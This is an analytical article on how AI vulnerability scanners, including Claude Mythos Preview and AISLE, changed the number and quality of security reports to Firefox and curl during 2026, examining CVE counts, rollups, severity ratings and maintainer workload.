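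The second stage is the reports that reached the engineers, and Grinstead's figure of fewer than 15 false positives applies to these. The third stage is the bugs that Mozilla fixed. As far as sfink knew, none of the 271 turned out to be false, but a count of fixed bugs will contain hardly any false ones whatever the quality of the reports behind it, because engineers rarely write and review a patch for a bug that doesn't exist.

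A Mozilla engineer said in May that easily more than 90% of the bugs had a test case. The others came from manual auditing.

### The model or the harness?

Mozilla credits the improvement to both better models and better ways of using them. To separate the two effects, it would have to run an old and a new model on the same code with the same harness, then run both again without the harness. It has published results for only some of these combinations, and never under the same conditions.

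| Model | Reading the code only | Running test cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Too many false claims to be practical | No published result |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No published result | 22 vulnerabilities in Anthropic's scan; an "impressive amount" in Mozilla's first experiments |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No published result | 271 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 150 |

The new model may explain only part of the jump in Firefox's security fixes in April, because Mozilla was also running many more searches in parallel by then and had repeatedly adjusted its pipeline. Mozilla counts a fix in the month it ships, so the April figure also includes bugs it found earlier. A reader discussing Mozilla's post asked whether Opus 4.6 had ever scanned the same code in the same way, but the answer isn't clear from the post.

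The closest thing to a comparison between Opus and Mythos Preview comes from sfink, whose team maintains the JavaScript engine. Scans with Opus brought a wave of bugs that then mostly died down, and Mythos Preview brought a larger wave of better bugs. This suggests that Mythos Preview found bugs in the engine that Opus had missed. However, sfink was relying on memory and saw only some of the reports, and the harness may also have improved between the two waves.

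After fixing one bug, Ireland asked Opus to look for similar mistakes elsewhere. It identified a possible one, worked on a test case for 20 minutes and then gave up. He suspected that Mythos Preview would have recognised the dead end a little sooner, leaving more time for real bugs. But a single search can't show much, especially as there may have been no bug to find.

The evidence suggests that the harness explains most of the reports' accuracy and the model explains much of their quantity. Most of the possible bugs the models flagged in 2026 were still false, and the harness kept nearly all of those from reaching an engineer. The REVELIO experiment also supports this view of accuracy, but its harness raised the number of real vulnerabilities without any change of model, so the harness must explain some of the quantity too. However, no harness can confirm a bug that the model never identifies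 or can't write a test for. This makes Grinstead's 50–50 split hard to interpret, since Mozilla would have got very little from either the model or the harness alone.

The harness may also matter less as models improve. Opus, in sfink's impression, needed a very good harness to find many bugs it could prove, while Mythos Preview needed much less help. Mozilla advises other projects to start with a modern model and very simple instructions, then build on them as they learn what works. If sfink is right, projects run by a few volunteers have the most to gain, since they can switch to a better model in an afternoon but may never have a fuzzing system like Firefox's.

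## April to December 2026: how the Firefox bugs were counted

Mozilla reported that Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs found with Mythos Preview, and that all of its April 2026 releases together fixed 423 security bugs. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities listed only about 40 entries for Firefox 150, but the three figures don't contradict one another because they count different things.

### Where the 423 fixes came from

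Mozilla broke down the total of 423 bugs in an FAQ at the end of its May post. The total included the 271 announced bugs, 41 that outsiders had reported, and 111 more that Mozilla had found itself. Mozilla divided these 111 roughly into thirds, or about 37 each. Mythos Preview found one third, but the fixes shipped in releases other than Firefox 150. Other models running in the same pipeline found another third, and older methods such as fuzzing found the rest.

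| Who or what found the bug | Fixes in April | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 | 64% |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 | 9% |
| Other models in Mozilla's pipeline | about 37 | 9% |
| Fuzzing and other older methods | about 37 | 9% |
| Outside reporters | 41 | 10% |

Mythos Preview therefore accounts for about 308 of the fixes, or 73%. The thirds are rough, so this share could be off by a couple of points. It would be 71% if the model's third was 30 bugs and 75% if it was 45. Adding the other models brings the pipeline's total to about 345 fixes, or 82%.

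The share due to AI of any kind is probably a bit higher, because outsiders use models too. Mozilla credited three CVEs to Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which had reported the bugs a couple of months earlier, and these are presumably among the 41 outside reports. If every outside report had come from a model, the share would be 91%, so the true figure should be between 82% and 91%.

April's total was about six and a half times that of March, when Mozilla fixed 60 to 70 bugs, and 17 times that of a typical month in 2025, when it fixed 20 to 30. Mythos Preview accounts for most, but not all, of the increase from March. Without the 308 bugs the model found, Mozilla would still have fixed about 115 in April.

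Without the whole pipeline, 78 fixes remain, more than twice as many as in the busiest month of 2025. The 41 outside reports alone exceed that month's total. Mozilla said outsiders were sending it many more reports, and better AI tools are the likely reason. The 37 or so bugs from older methods are harder to explain, but they may include a backlog that Mozilla cleared while so many engineers were working on security.

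These shares also don't show what would have happened without Mythos Preview. Mozilla would probably have found some of the 308 bugs anyway by running Opus 4.6 over the same files for longer.

### Forty-one entries, three of them for Anthropic

Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026042145* (2026), a bulletin from the day Firefox 150 came out, covers 41 vulnerabilities. Mozilla announced 271 the same day. Mozilla's FAQ includes a reader's question about the discrepancy: the announcement gave one number, "but I count something different."

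Few outsiders could try Mythos Preview, and Mozilla was offering Firefox as evidence of what the model could do. But Mozilla had credited only three CVEs to Anthropic, and those bugs came from earlier work. A sceptic could therefore argue that the public record supported three findings by Anthropic and none by Mythos Preview.

Mozilla replied that one CVE can cover many bugs. It normally gives each flaw reported by an outsider its own CVE, but it grouped most of the bugs its staff found into a few shared entries, which it calls rollups. Firefox 150 had three rollups, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs, or 316 in all.

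The CVE numbers in Mozilla's reply run from 6746 to 6786. That is exactly 41 numbers, so the three rollups are almost certainly among the 41 entries in the bulletin. The other 38 entries would then cover one bug each, and Firefox 150 fixed about 354 security bugs. (It is a coincidence that outsiders also reported 41 bugs in April.)

The rollups contain 45 more bugs than the 271 that Mozilla announced. The extra bugs came from the security team's daily searches with fuzzers, other models and manual inspection. This fits the breakdown of the 423 bugs, in which other models and older methods found about 74 across the month's releases.

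Mozilla was grouping bugs before Mythos Preview existed, so it did not start the practice to make the model look good or to hide anything. *Security/Firefox/Security Bug Life Cycle/Security Advisories*, a guide for Mozilla staff, describes how to tag each fixed bug for its own entry, for the rollup, or for no entry. The guide uses Firefox 71, a version from 2019, as its example.

The three Anthropic CVEs show how much the count depended on who ran the model. When Anthropic's researchers found and reported a bug, Anthropic got a CVE and the credit, but a bug that Mozilla's engineers found with Anthropic's model went into a rollup as Mozilla's own.

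The reply answers the objection about the number of entries, but it can't prove that Mythos Preview found 271 of the 316 bugs. Outsiders can learn little from the rollups in later advisories. In the advisory for July's Firefox 153, for example, Mozilla (2026) credited one rollup to 14 named people and the Mozilla Fuzzing Team. It wrote only that "some of these bugs showed evidence of memory corruption" and named no model.

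Outsiders mostly have to take Mozilla's word for the 271. The claim is believable because the release had more than ten times a normal month's fixes, which needs some explanation, and the 12 reports Mozilla opened early describe serious bugs. Outsiders should be able to check more of the claim as Mozilla opens the separate reports behind each rollup.

### What the ratings mean

Mozilla rated two-thirds of the 271 bugs sec-high.

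| Rating | When Mozilla uses it | Bugs among the 271 |
|---|---|---|
| sec-critical | Technically the same as sec-high, but the flaw is already public or Mozilla knows of attacks | 0 |
| sec-high | Normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw | 180 |
| sec-moderate | It would be sec-high, but the victim has to take unusual and complicated steps | 80 |
| sec-low | Annoying but far from harming anyone, such as a safe crash | 11 |

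The difference between high and critical therefore depends on what other people know about the flaw. In July, Mozilla (2026) rated two flaws critical in Firefox ESR 140.13, a version of the slower-changing Extended Support Release meant mainly for organisations. Code for exploiting both was public, though Mozilla knew of no attacks. Without that code, both would presumably have been rated sec-high.

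The key on Mozilla's public list of advisories defines the ratings differently, by what an attacker could do. Under that key, a critical flaw lets an attacker run code and install software, and a high one lets an attacker steal sensitive data from other sites or tamper with those sites. Somebody who applies that key to "180 sec-high bugs" will think there were 180 ways to steal data, which Mozilla has not shown.

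A real attack on Firefox usually needs several flaws that work together. For example, a flaw in the JIT compiler, which turns a page's JavaScript into machine code as it runs, can give an attacker control of a content process. The attacker still needs another flaw to escape the sandbox and reach the user's files.

The operating system adds another obstacle, address space layout randomisation, which places a program's memory at unpredictable addresses so that an attacker doesn't know where to find the code or data to misuse. A flaw that leaks the contents of memory can reveal the addresses. A complete attack might therefore need three of the 180 bugs, and most sets of three could not be combined into one.

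In Anthropic's earlier experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 exploited only two of the Firefox flaws it had found, and neither attack had to get past the sandbox. Mythos Preview might have done better, but Mozilla didn't try to find out how many of the 271 bugs an attacker could exploit.

It rates bugs by their crash symptoms instead. A failed attempt at an attack would prove little, since a more skilled attacker might succeed.

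Trying to judge whether each bug was exploitable would also take a lot of time. If each one took an engineer three days, all 180 would take 540 working days, more than two years, and every bug would still need a fix.

Rating bugs by their symptoms is a sensible way to decide what to fix, but the ratings are a poor measure of how much danger users were in. Some of the 180 bugs, though nobody knows how many, are probably useless to an attacker.

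Mozilla also fixes moderate- and low-severity bugs, partly because they are still errors in the code and partly because each fix adds a little protection if another defence fails.

### Were they zero-days?

Mozilla titled its April announcement *The zero-days are numbered*, which encouraged people to call all 271 bugs zero-days. Strictly, a bug is a zero-day only if attackers knew about it before Mozilla had a fix, and Mozilla gave no evidence of this for any of the 271. Its ratings suggest otherwise, because it would have rated a serious flaw sec-critical if it had known of attacks, and none of the 271 has that rating.

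Attackers may still have known about a few of the bugs, since some were 15 or 20 years old and people who collect flaws for attacks don't announce what they have. But that is a guess about an unknown number of bugs, and it doesn't justify applying the word to all of them.

Some people use "zero-day" more loosely for any vulnerability that the software's maker didn't know about. In that sense, the word fits most of the 271 bugs but is odd for the 11 rated sec-low. The phrase "previously unknown vulnerabilities, 180 of them rated high" is much less likely to mislead.

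### One entry for each bug

Mozilla kept using rollups through the summer. In August, it changed the rollups' title from "memory safety bugs" to "internally found bugs" and widened the description to cover other kinds of security flaw (Mozilla, 2026). For Firefox 155, on 1 September, it rated one rollup high as a whole, although the rollup linked to separate lists of high, moderate and low bugs (Mozilla, 2026). A count of high-rated entries would have included that rollup once, however many high-rated bugs it contained.

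By 13 October, Mozilla had begun giving every internally found bug a separate advisory entry, according to a note in its *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026). Braun and Kerschbaumer wrote in Mozilla's November newsletter that this was in anticipation of a possible change to the rules for numbering CVEs.

Firefox 159 came out on 27 October with 167 CVEs, according to *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), a report on the Japanese security news site Security NEXT. Mozilla rated 108 of them high, 52 moderate and 7 low, and none critical. 窓の杜's *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース* (2026) gives a total of 99 vulnerabilities for Firefox 160, which came out on 10 November.

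| Release | Date in 2026 | Entries | Rollups among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150 | 21 April | 41 | 3, covering 316 bugs |
| Firefox 153 | 21 July | 63 | 3 |
| Firefox 154 | 18 August | 58 | 4 |
| Firefox 155 | 1 September | 29 | 4 |
| Firefox 159 | 27 October | 167 | none |
| Firefox 160 | 10 November | 99 | none |

Firefox 159 fixed about half as many flaws as Firefox 150 (167 against roughly 354), although it has four times as many entries. The September total is the most misleading in the table, because the four rollups in Firefox 155 could contain anywhere from a handful of bugs to several hundred.

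The faster release cycle makes versions even harder to compare. In the spring and summer, Mozilla released a new version every four or five weeks. It now releases one every two weeks, and OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 161* (2026) gives 8 December as the planned date for Firefox 162. Each version therefore contains fixes from a shorter period. The number of bugs fixed per week was about 89 for Firefox 150, about 84 for Firefox 159 and about 50 for Firefox 160.

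Mozilla also publishes smaller updates in the weeks between releases, so an urgent fix no longer has to wait long. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 159.0.1* (2026) lists one high-rated flaw, fixed on 3 November, and its *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1* (2026) lists two more, fixed on 17 November.

An entry now normally stands for one bug, so the late-autumn releases can be roughly compared with April's. Firefox 159, Firefox 160 and the two small updates covered four weeks and contained 269 fixes, a little under two-thirds of April's 423 and about ten times the monthly rate in 2025. The count of 269 may be slightly low, because Mozilla's staff guide allows for fixed bugs that get no entry.

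The number of fixes had fallen by November but was still high. The drop might mean Mozilla was running out of bugs its current models could find. But engineers can only write and review so many patches, so the number of fixes may depend as much on the team's capacity as on how many bugs were in the code.

The bugs had not obviously become less serious either. About 65% of the flaws in Firefox 159 were high severity, 31% moderate and 4% low, compared with 66%, 30% and 4% of the 271 Mythos Preview bugs. The similarity may be partly coincidence, because the Firefox 159 total also includes outsiders' reports.

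CVE totals are no better for comparing browsers. Arghire (2026) reports in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* that a Chrome update fixed 52 bugs in the same week that Firefox 159 fixed more than three times as many. Four of the Chrome bugs were critical, and none of the Firefox bugs were. As Braun and Kerschbaumer point out, software makers don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they find themselves, so a company that publishes everything can look worse than one that publishes little.

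Adding up the bugs in all of Mozilla's advisories can also mean counting the same bug more than once. On 24 November, Mozilla published five advisories, one each for Firefox 161, two ESR versions of Firefox and two versions of Thunderbird, an email program that shares much of Firefox's code. A single old bug can appear in all five.

### Who gets the credit

The new entries give more information about each bug but less about who found it. The old rollups named some of the people involved, but since October Mozilla has credited its own finds just to "Mozilla". All three flaws in the small November updates have that credit, with no indication of whether a model, a fuzzer or a person found them.

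Mozilla's summer advisories for Firefox 153, 154 and 155 name no AI model and credit nothing to Anthropic. But Braun and Kerschbaumer confirmed in November that Mozilla was still using leading language models to find and fix security bugs, so searching the advisories for "Claude" won't reliably show whether that work continued.

Mozilla built its AI pipeline on its fuzzing system, so a model could easily have found some of the bugs credited to the fuzzing team. In Firefox 154, Mozilla credited that team with four individual flaws, including two ways around the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. A fuzzer that looks for crashes would be unlikely to find these bypasses.

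OpenAI stands out among the outside groups. Mozilla credited OpenAI employee Amy Burnett with reporting three flaws in Firefox 153 and five in Firefox 154, mostly in the JavaScript engine and its WebAssembly code, which runs compiled programs inside web pages. The first 20 entries in the Firefox 158 advisory are all rated high, and 6 of them are credited to Burnett, 9 to Mozilla, and 5 to other outsiders. Burnett probably used OpenAI's models, but Mozilla's entries don't record how she found the flaws.

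Among smaller companies, Nebula Security reported two high-rated WebAssembly flaws in Firefox 153, and a researcher at Snyk Security Labs reported a moderate one in Firefox 154. Most of the other outside credits in these advisories go to individuals, who may or may not have used AI, so the estimate for April can't be repeated for later months. For April, Mozilla explained what its pipeline had found, which is information the advisories alone don't contain.

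It is unclear whether Mozilla has started scanning new patches, which in May it planned to do "in the near future". Mozilla expected this to work at least as well as searching one file at a time, because a model can start from a patch as easily as from a file. Braun and Kerschbaumer don't mention the plan in their November newsletter, and the advisories would show little sign of the scanning, because a bug that a model catches in a new patch never reaches users and doesn't need a CVE.

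## March to November 2026: curl's reports become accurate and too many

The reports reaching curl also changed while Mozilla was working through its own findings. Stenberg (2026) noted in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* that two weeks after curl closed its bounty at the end of January, fewer reports were arriving, but some were still slop. Slop was rare after curl returned to HackerOne in March.

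By late April, curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg's team was confirming 15 to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, roughly three times the share in 2025. Together, those increases meant the team was confirming vulnerabilities at about six times the 2025 rate. More of the other reports described ordinary bugs, too. Stenberg could tell that nearly all the senders were using AI from the wording and from duplicates that matched in more detail than two people writing separately would manage.

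Somebody asked Stenberg online what curl had done to bring about the improvement. He answered (as bagder, his username), "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". That leaves out the bounty, which had ended only a month earlier. Some people who just wanted money had presumably gone elsewhere. But slop was still arriving in February, after the payments had stopped. When Stenberg asked other maintainers on Mastodon, people from 27 other projects said they were seeing the same trend. The poll was informal, and maintainers who had noticed nothing had less reason to answer. Still, those projects can't all have closed a bounty in January, so better tools are the likelier cause.

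The team now had to decide whether accurate reports described vulnerabilities. In one week of April it received seven reports, and only one described a vulnerability. Many recent reports had turned out to describe ordinary bugs or unclear documentation, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. A week later he confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then decided that the report, though accurate, described just a bug, as Stenberg (2026) recounts in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*.

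### The Mythos scan

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed a contract for access and waited weeks. Eventually, someone who already had access ran a scan for him and sent him the results on 6 May.

The scan covered all 178,000 lines of curl's command-line tool and library. According to a note near the top of the model's report, it was unlikely to find anything in the most heavily used parts, because people had fuzzed and audited them for years. The scan found nothing in those parts and no memory errors anywhere, but the report listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities".

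Stenberg was amused by the word "confirmed", since only the model had confirmed the five findings. His security team spent several hours on them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives, because curl's documentation already described the shortcomings the model had found.

According to a note on method, several copies of the model read files in parallel, and the main session checked each suspected flaw by rereading the source code. The note mentions no test cases. The scan therefore resembles Mozilla's early audits, in which models only read the code, more than the pipeline that found the Firefox bugs. Mythos Preview was clearly much better at reading code than the models in those audits. Besides the five claims, it described about twenty ordinary bugs very well, with hardly any false positives, and it was unreliable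 only when it called something a vulnerability.

Test cases might not have exposed the three false positives. The code had the reported shortcomings, so a test would probably have run as the model predicted. Rejecting the claims required knowing what curl's developers promise its users.

Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more bugs, or more advanced ones, than the AI tools curl had already used. He wrote that it might be a little better, but not enough to make much difference, and that he could judge it only on curl.

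In the same post he wrote that AI analysers are significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional analyser. For instance, they can use information about how other people's libraries work to detect when curl uses one wrongly. He expected any project that had not yet tried such a tool to find a huge number of flaws with one, and warned that attackers would find them if the project did not. These views are compatible with his doubt that Mythos Preview was far better than other models. He also had not yet seen an AI tool report a new kind of vulnerability, only more examples of mistakes that programmers already knew about.

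### Why one vulnerability and not 271?

Firefox is far bigger than curl, but probably not big enough for size alone to explain Mozilla's 271 vulnerabilities. At curl's rate of one per 178,000 lines, Firefox would need about 48 million lines of code, some 270 times as many as curl. A browser is also easier to attack, line for line, because it runs programs written by strangers, while curl mostly transfers what its user has asked for.

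Earlier AI scans had also led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, or about one for every 600 to 900 lines of code. Stenberg thought it natural that the first tools had found the most bugs, since the easy ones were still there to find. Firefox had also gone through AI scans, but only for about two months, and it had much more code to search.

Mozilla also ran the model over and over in a pipeline it kept adjusting, while curl got one scan by one person.

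The best evidence on this point is the next curl release, version 8.21.0, which came out on 24 June. It fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project, and one of them came from the Mythos scan. Some of the others may have been in code written after the scan, but most were probably in files that Mythos Preview had read, and one was 25 years old. So neither the earlier tools nor decades of careful work had removed all of curl's vulnerabilities. But finding the other 17 took many people with many tools, and 18 is still far fewer than 271. The model probably found one vulnerability rather than ten or fifteen because there was only a single scan. The size of the program and the earlier fixes better explain why it didn't find hundreds.

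### What other searches found

AISLE, whose analyser had found some of curl's vulnerabilities in 2025, counted six of June's 18 vulnerabilities as its own (AISLE, 2026). It credited three to the AI company with the next-highest count and one each to researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. AISLE had a strong commercial interest in this comparison. It also wrote that Stenberg's post about Mythos had prompted the surge of research behind the record. The post may have contributed, but reports were already arriving at double the 2025 rate in April.

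One of AISLE's six was the 25-year-old flaw. A program can prove its identity to a server with a certificate, and curl keeps connections open for reuse to save time. If the program switched to a different certificate, curl could keep using the old connection, and the server would still treat the program as the first identity. The flaw involves no memory error, so a sanitizer wouldn't detect it.

On 24 August, Stenberg posted that curl had only three vulnerabilities waiting for the next release. Mythos had found no more, and OpenAI's Codex Security listed none. AISLE then scanned the code and sent 29 reports by the next day. Within days, curl's team accepted six of them as low-severity vulnerabilities. AISLE's founder described the episode in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026).

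Fort fairly points out that Stenberg had published the empty results before AISLE began, and that curl's maintainers decided which findings counted. But the order of the scans helped AISLE. Anything Mythos and Codex Security had found earlier was already fixed or waiting for release, so they could get credit only for what they had missed the first time. A new tool often finds something after earlier tools have stopped finding anything, and nobody ran the scans in the opposite order.

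Three weeks later, on 15 September, Luna Tong reported the worst curl flaw in years, a use-after-free that curl rated high. Tong found it with Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that runs on the company's strongest models, including Mythos, according to *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026). An empty scan result is weak evidence that code is clean. If this flaw was already in the code in August, AISLE missed it, and so did Mythos in the scan that found nothing left to report to Stenberg.

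AISLE then audited curl at Stenberg's request. By its own count, it found 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities published with the October release (Stenberg had announced 22 a week before). That brought its total to 35 in twelve months, along with 160 other bugs. These figures come from a sales page, but the vulnerabilities are publicly credited to their finders, so anyone can check those counts. The same page includes warm praise from Stenberg. In November, AISLE announced that the AI company Cohere had bought it.

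Together, these searches led curl to publish about 70 vulnerabilities between January and mid-October. The bounty had led to the discovery of 81 in its first six years.

### More work per report

In late May, when reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024, Stenberg described their effect on him in *The pressure*. He normally works about 50 hours a week on curl and was now working more than he ever had. He spent nearly every hour of the day checking claims, writing patches, working out when each bug had entered the code, drafting advisories and corresponding with reporters. His wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours, and he was worried about his teammates. He wrote that the team could have ignored the reports but felt responsible for software that runs on practically every device in the world.

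Accurate reports also take longer to deal with than bad ones, according to Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). If a report depends on a function that doesn't exist, a maintainer can search for the function and close the report. If the function exists and does what the reporter says, the maintainer has to work out who could be harmed and how, which takes hours to days. Fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. So curl had more reports to answer, and each one took more work.

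Duplicates made the problem worse because many people were running the same tools on the same code. Whenever curl announced vulnerabilities, researchers also gave the announcements to their models to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes.

The slides include an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security tools. Using AI to scan a business application of 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers review them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including any fixes. A company that scans its own code pays for both the scan and the review, but curl's reporters pay only for the scan.

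### A month off

The maintainers stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July, a break Stenberg called the "summer of bliss". They paused the form on HackerOne, and Stenberg's announcement warned that emailing reports to the security address wouldn't work either. The rules for organisations that issue CVEs require an answer within 72 hours for some critical flaws. Stenberg told the people who enforce the rules that curl would ignore that deadline, and that they could issue an emergency CVE themselves if necessary.

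They never had to. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg reports that one person emailed him a vulnerability anyway and he ignored it. Within days the maintainers felt relieved, and they went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation. Paying support customers could still reach the team, which might have persuaded worried companies to sign up. None did, and Stenberg concluded that companies weren't worried.

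He expected the reports people had saved up to arrive all at once in August. Three weeks after curl reopened, only three vulnerabilities were waiting for release, so if the reports did arrive together, few of them described vulnerabilities. Version 8.22.0, released on 2 September, came with ten CVEs, six of them from AISLE's late scan.

Stenberg admits that nobody knows whether attackers gained anything from the pause. If Tong had found the high-severity flaw on 1 July, her report would have waited a month before anyone at curl read it, about as long as the team later took to write and release the fix. No such report arrived, so the pause did curl very little harm. A project that stopped reading reports every summer would eventually leave a serious one waiting.

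### Minor flaws in the open

The number of reports grew further in October. Stenberg sat down one Saturday to catch up, but about ten new reports arrived each day that weekend and in the days after, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Even at an hour and a half per report, his lowest estimate in 2025, ten reports would take the team fifteen hours a day. By the end of that week the team had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities for the next release.

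The team decided that from 26 October, reporters should file flaws of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub. Flaws rated high or critical stay private, and a reporter who isn't sure can still ask on HackerOne. The change affects most of the work, since the team had quickly rated over 90% of recent submissions below high severity.

Stenberg (2026) concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the policy doesn't reduce the work per report, but he hopes to share that work among more people. Outsiders can now question a claim, help write the advisory, and look for related mistakes before a release, while they are still easy to fix. Maintainers mark each new report "ASSESS" and later change the mark to "NONE", "LOW" or "MEDIUM". Anyone with a good argument can ask them to reconsider.

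Attackers can read the public reports too, and Stenberg accepts that this will give them slightly longer to exploit the flaws. Fixes were already public before each release, but now an explanation of the flaw, often with a working test case, is public before the fix exists. Keeping reports private may not have hidden much, though, since models can work out attacks from fixes alone, as Ament and colleagues found with Firefox.

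A reporter might also publish a severe flaw, thinking it is minor. Stenberg considers this unlikely because reporters almost never understate how serious their findings are.

Stenberg decided to be stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. The team also discussed dismissing all low-severity reports, which would have been simpler. But a reporter whom curl turns away can appeal, and if the flaw is a real vulnerability, somebody else will issue the CVE. The team would then face the same work with less control over it.

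curl was also getting more code changes written with AI, often from people who seemed not to understand what they were submitting. It now allows each contributor two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI.

### Why not ignore them?

People who object to AI on ethical grounds kept telling Stenberg to "ignore the slop". In a post with that title, he replied that the reports describe real problems, some of them vulnerabilities, and that a flaw is just as dangerous when a model finds it. Ignoring the reports would leave curl's users exposed. An open-source project usually has no legal duty to fix anything, but curl would lose its reputation, and some of its developers sell support contracts that promise secure releases.

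Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, also refuses to call the reports slop, because they are typically correct. He had received hundreds in the preceding months and believed AI had played some part in every one, so ignoring reports made with AI would have meant ignoring them all.

The people Stenberg was arguing with are partly right. Accurate reports are as easy to produce in bulk as slop was, and they still take someone else hours to answer. They are hundreds of lines long and explain the same thing several times. Stenberg is annoyed by reporters who let the AI do all the communicating, and he asks for one short paragraph written by a human at the top. But he can't treat an accurate report like slop, because it may describe a vulnerability.

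Reporters now usually send good reproducers. Making one used to be complicated, but Stenberg says it now takes "a prompt or two". He adds that AI is still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, as human reporters have always been.

### Forty-five true stories, five vulnerabilities

curl soon had a large sample to test this on. Anthropic opened OSS Scanner to open-source projects on 8 October. In the six months before, its models had flagged more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in important software, and people had been able to review only about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Projects that join the service get the models' reports directly, with no human review. Cornelißen objects that this solves Anthropic's problem by moving the checking to the maintainers, and whether it also helps them depends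 on how much time they have. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page describes the service as meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

By that description, curl was a doubtful candidate, but one of its maintainers, Max Dymond, signed it up in late October. Early on 5 November, the project received an automated email listing 45 security vulnerabilities. The scanner rated one medium and 44 low, and listed 23 ordinary bugs separately. Each finding came with a report and a reproducer, and many had a suggested patch. Stenberg filed the 45 on GitHub over several days so that his colleagues didn't have to face them all at once.

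The team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, including the one the scanner had rated medium. It judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The last was completely wrong, and the model's proposed patch would have created the vulnerability described in the report.

| Reports to curl | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty, 2019 to start of 2024 (415) | 64 (15%) | 77 (19%) | 274 (66%) |
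| Mythos scan, May 2026 (5 claims) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AISLE, August 2026 (29, by its own count) | 6 (21%) | 22 (76%) | 1 (3%) |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 (45 claims) | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) | 4 (9%) |

Of OSS Scanner's 45 findings, 41 (91%) described something that needed fixing, compared with about a third of bounty reports from before AI slop. Its confirmed rate was lower than that of those bounty reports, so a project that looked only at the confirmed rate would think OSS Scanner's reports were nearly as bad as those of 2025, when almost all reports were worthless.

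The rate also depends on how strict the maintainers are. curl had recently raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities in the spring. This makes it risky to compare November's 11% with April's 15 to 16%. For a safer comparison, *curl on OSS-Scanner* notes that ordinary bugs had made up about 43% of the year's earlier reports.

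Stenberg's *Trailing dots are the worst* describes three bugs that curl fixed in June, all involving web addresses in which the site's name ends with a dot. In one, a site at "example.co.uk." could set a cookie for every site under "co.uk.", because the dot caused the check that normally prevents this to fail. In another, the code that tracks which sites require encryption mishandled a name ending in two dots. The third bug made curl treat a numerical address followed by a dot as a name.

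Stenberg cites the cookie bug as one that got a CVE. A name with one final dot is valid, so a malicious site could plausibly send a visitor to one. A name with two final dots is invalid and can't be looked up on the internet, so a user would have to set it up on their own machine first. Both bugs are real, and a reproducer could demonstrate either one. They differ in whether an attacker could create the necessary conditions, which can't be determined from the code alone.

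This is harder to judge for curl than for Firefox. A test case for Firefox is normally a web page, and an attacker can put anything on a web page, so a page that corrupts the browser's memory is close to proof of a vulnerability. A test case for curl's library is often a small program that calls it, and the curl project normally trusts the author of such a program. The program might combine options that no real application combines. The library has an almost infinite number of such combinations, and Stenberg complains that AI models keep trying them and reporting every oddity as a vulnerability. Sometimes the fault would appear every time an application ran, so its programmer would notice it at once. For many of these claims, running a test would not show whether the fault is a vulnerability.

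No curl user seems to have run into the bugs in the November batch. Stenberg calls them theoretical, and many are unlikely to cause trouble. But they were errors in curl's code, and someone had to read the long reports and write the fixes, because only a few of the suggested patches were almost right. By 18 November, eleven of the bugs had still not been dealt with, and the team had not started on the 23 that the scanner had labeled ordinary.

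Other projects have also fallen behind on reports from Anthropic, including those that people check before sending. By 2 November, the company had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the reports were recent, and projects may have fixed other vulnerabilities without telling the company.

curl had asked for its 45 reports, and Stenberg acknowledges that strangers would probably have sent many of them anyway. But if the findings stay this trivial, he wrote, curl may reconsider taking part.

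## March to December 2026: what other projects and reward programmes received

Security reports to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system behind most web servers and every Android phone, stopped being mainly slop at about the same time as those to curl. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who had found the slop more funny than worrying, described the change at a conference in March. *AI bug reports went from junk to legit overnight* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) quotes him as saying that "something happened a month ago, and the world switched". The reports were still made with AI, but they now described real bugs.

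Kroah-Hartman didn't know what caused the switch. He thought either many tools had improved or more people had started looking. The reports came from many different groups and companies, he said. Claude Mythos Preview can't be the explanation, because Anthropic announced it more than a month after the switch. He also said that security teams at other big projects, who compare notes informally, were all seeing the same thing. That agrees with Stenberg's poll of maintainers, though the two men may have heard from some of the same people.

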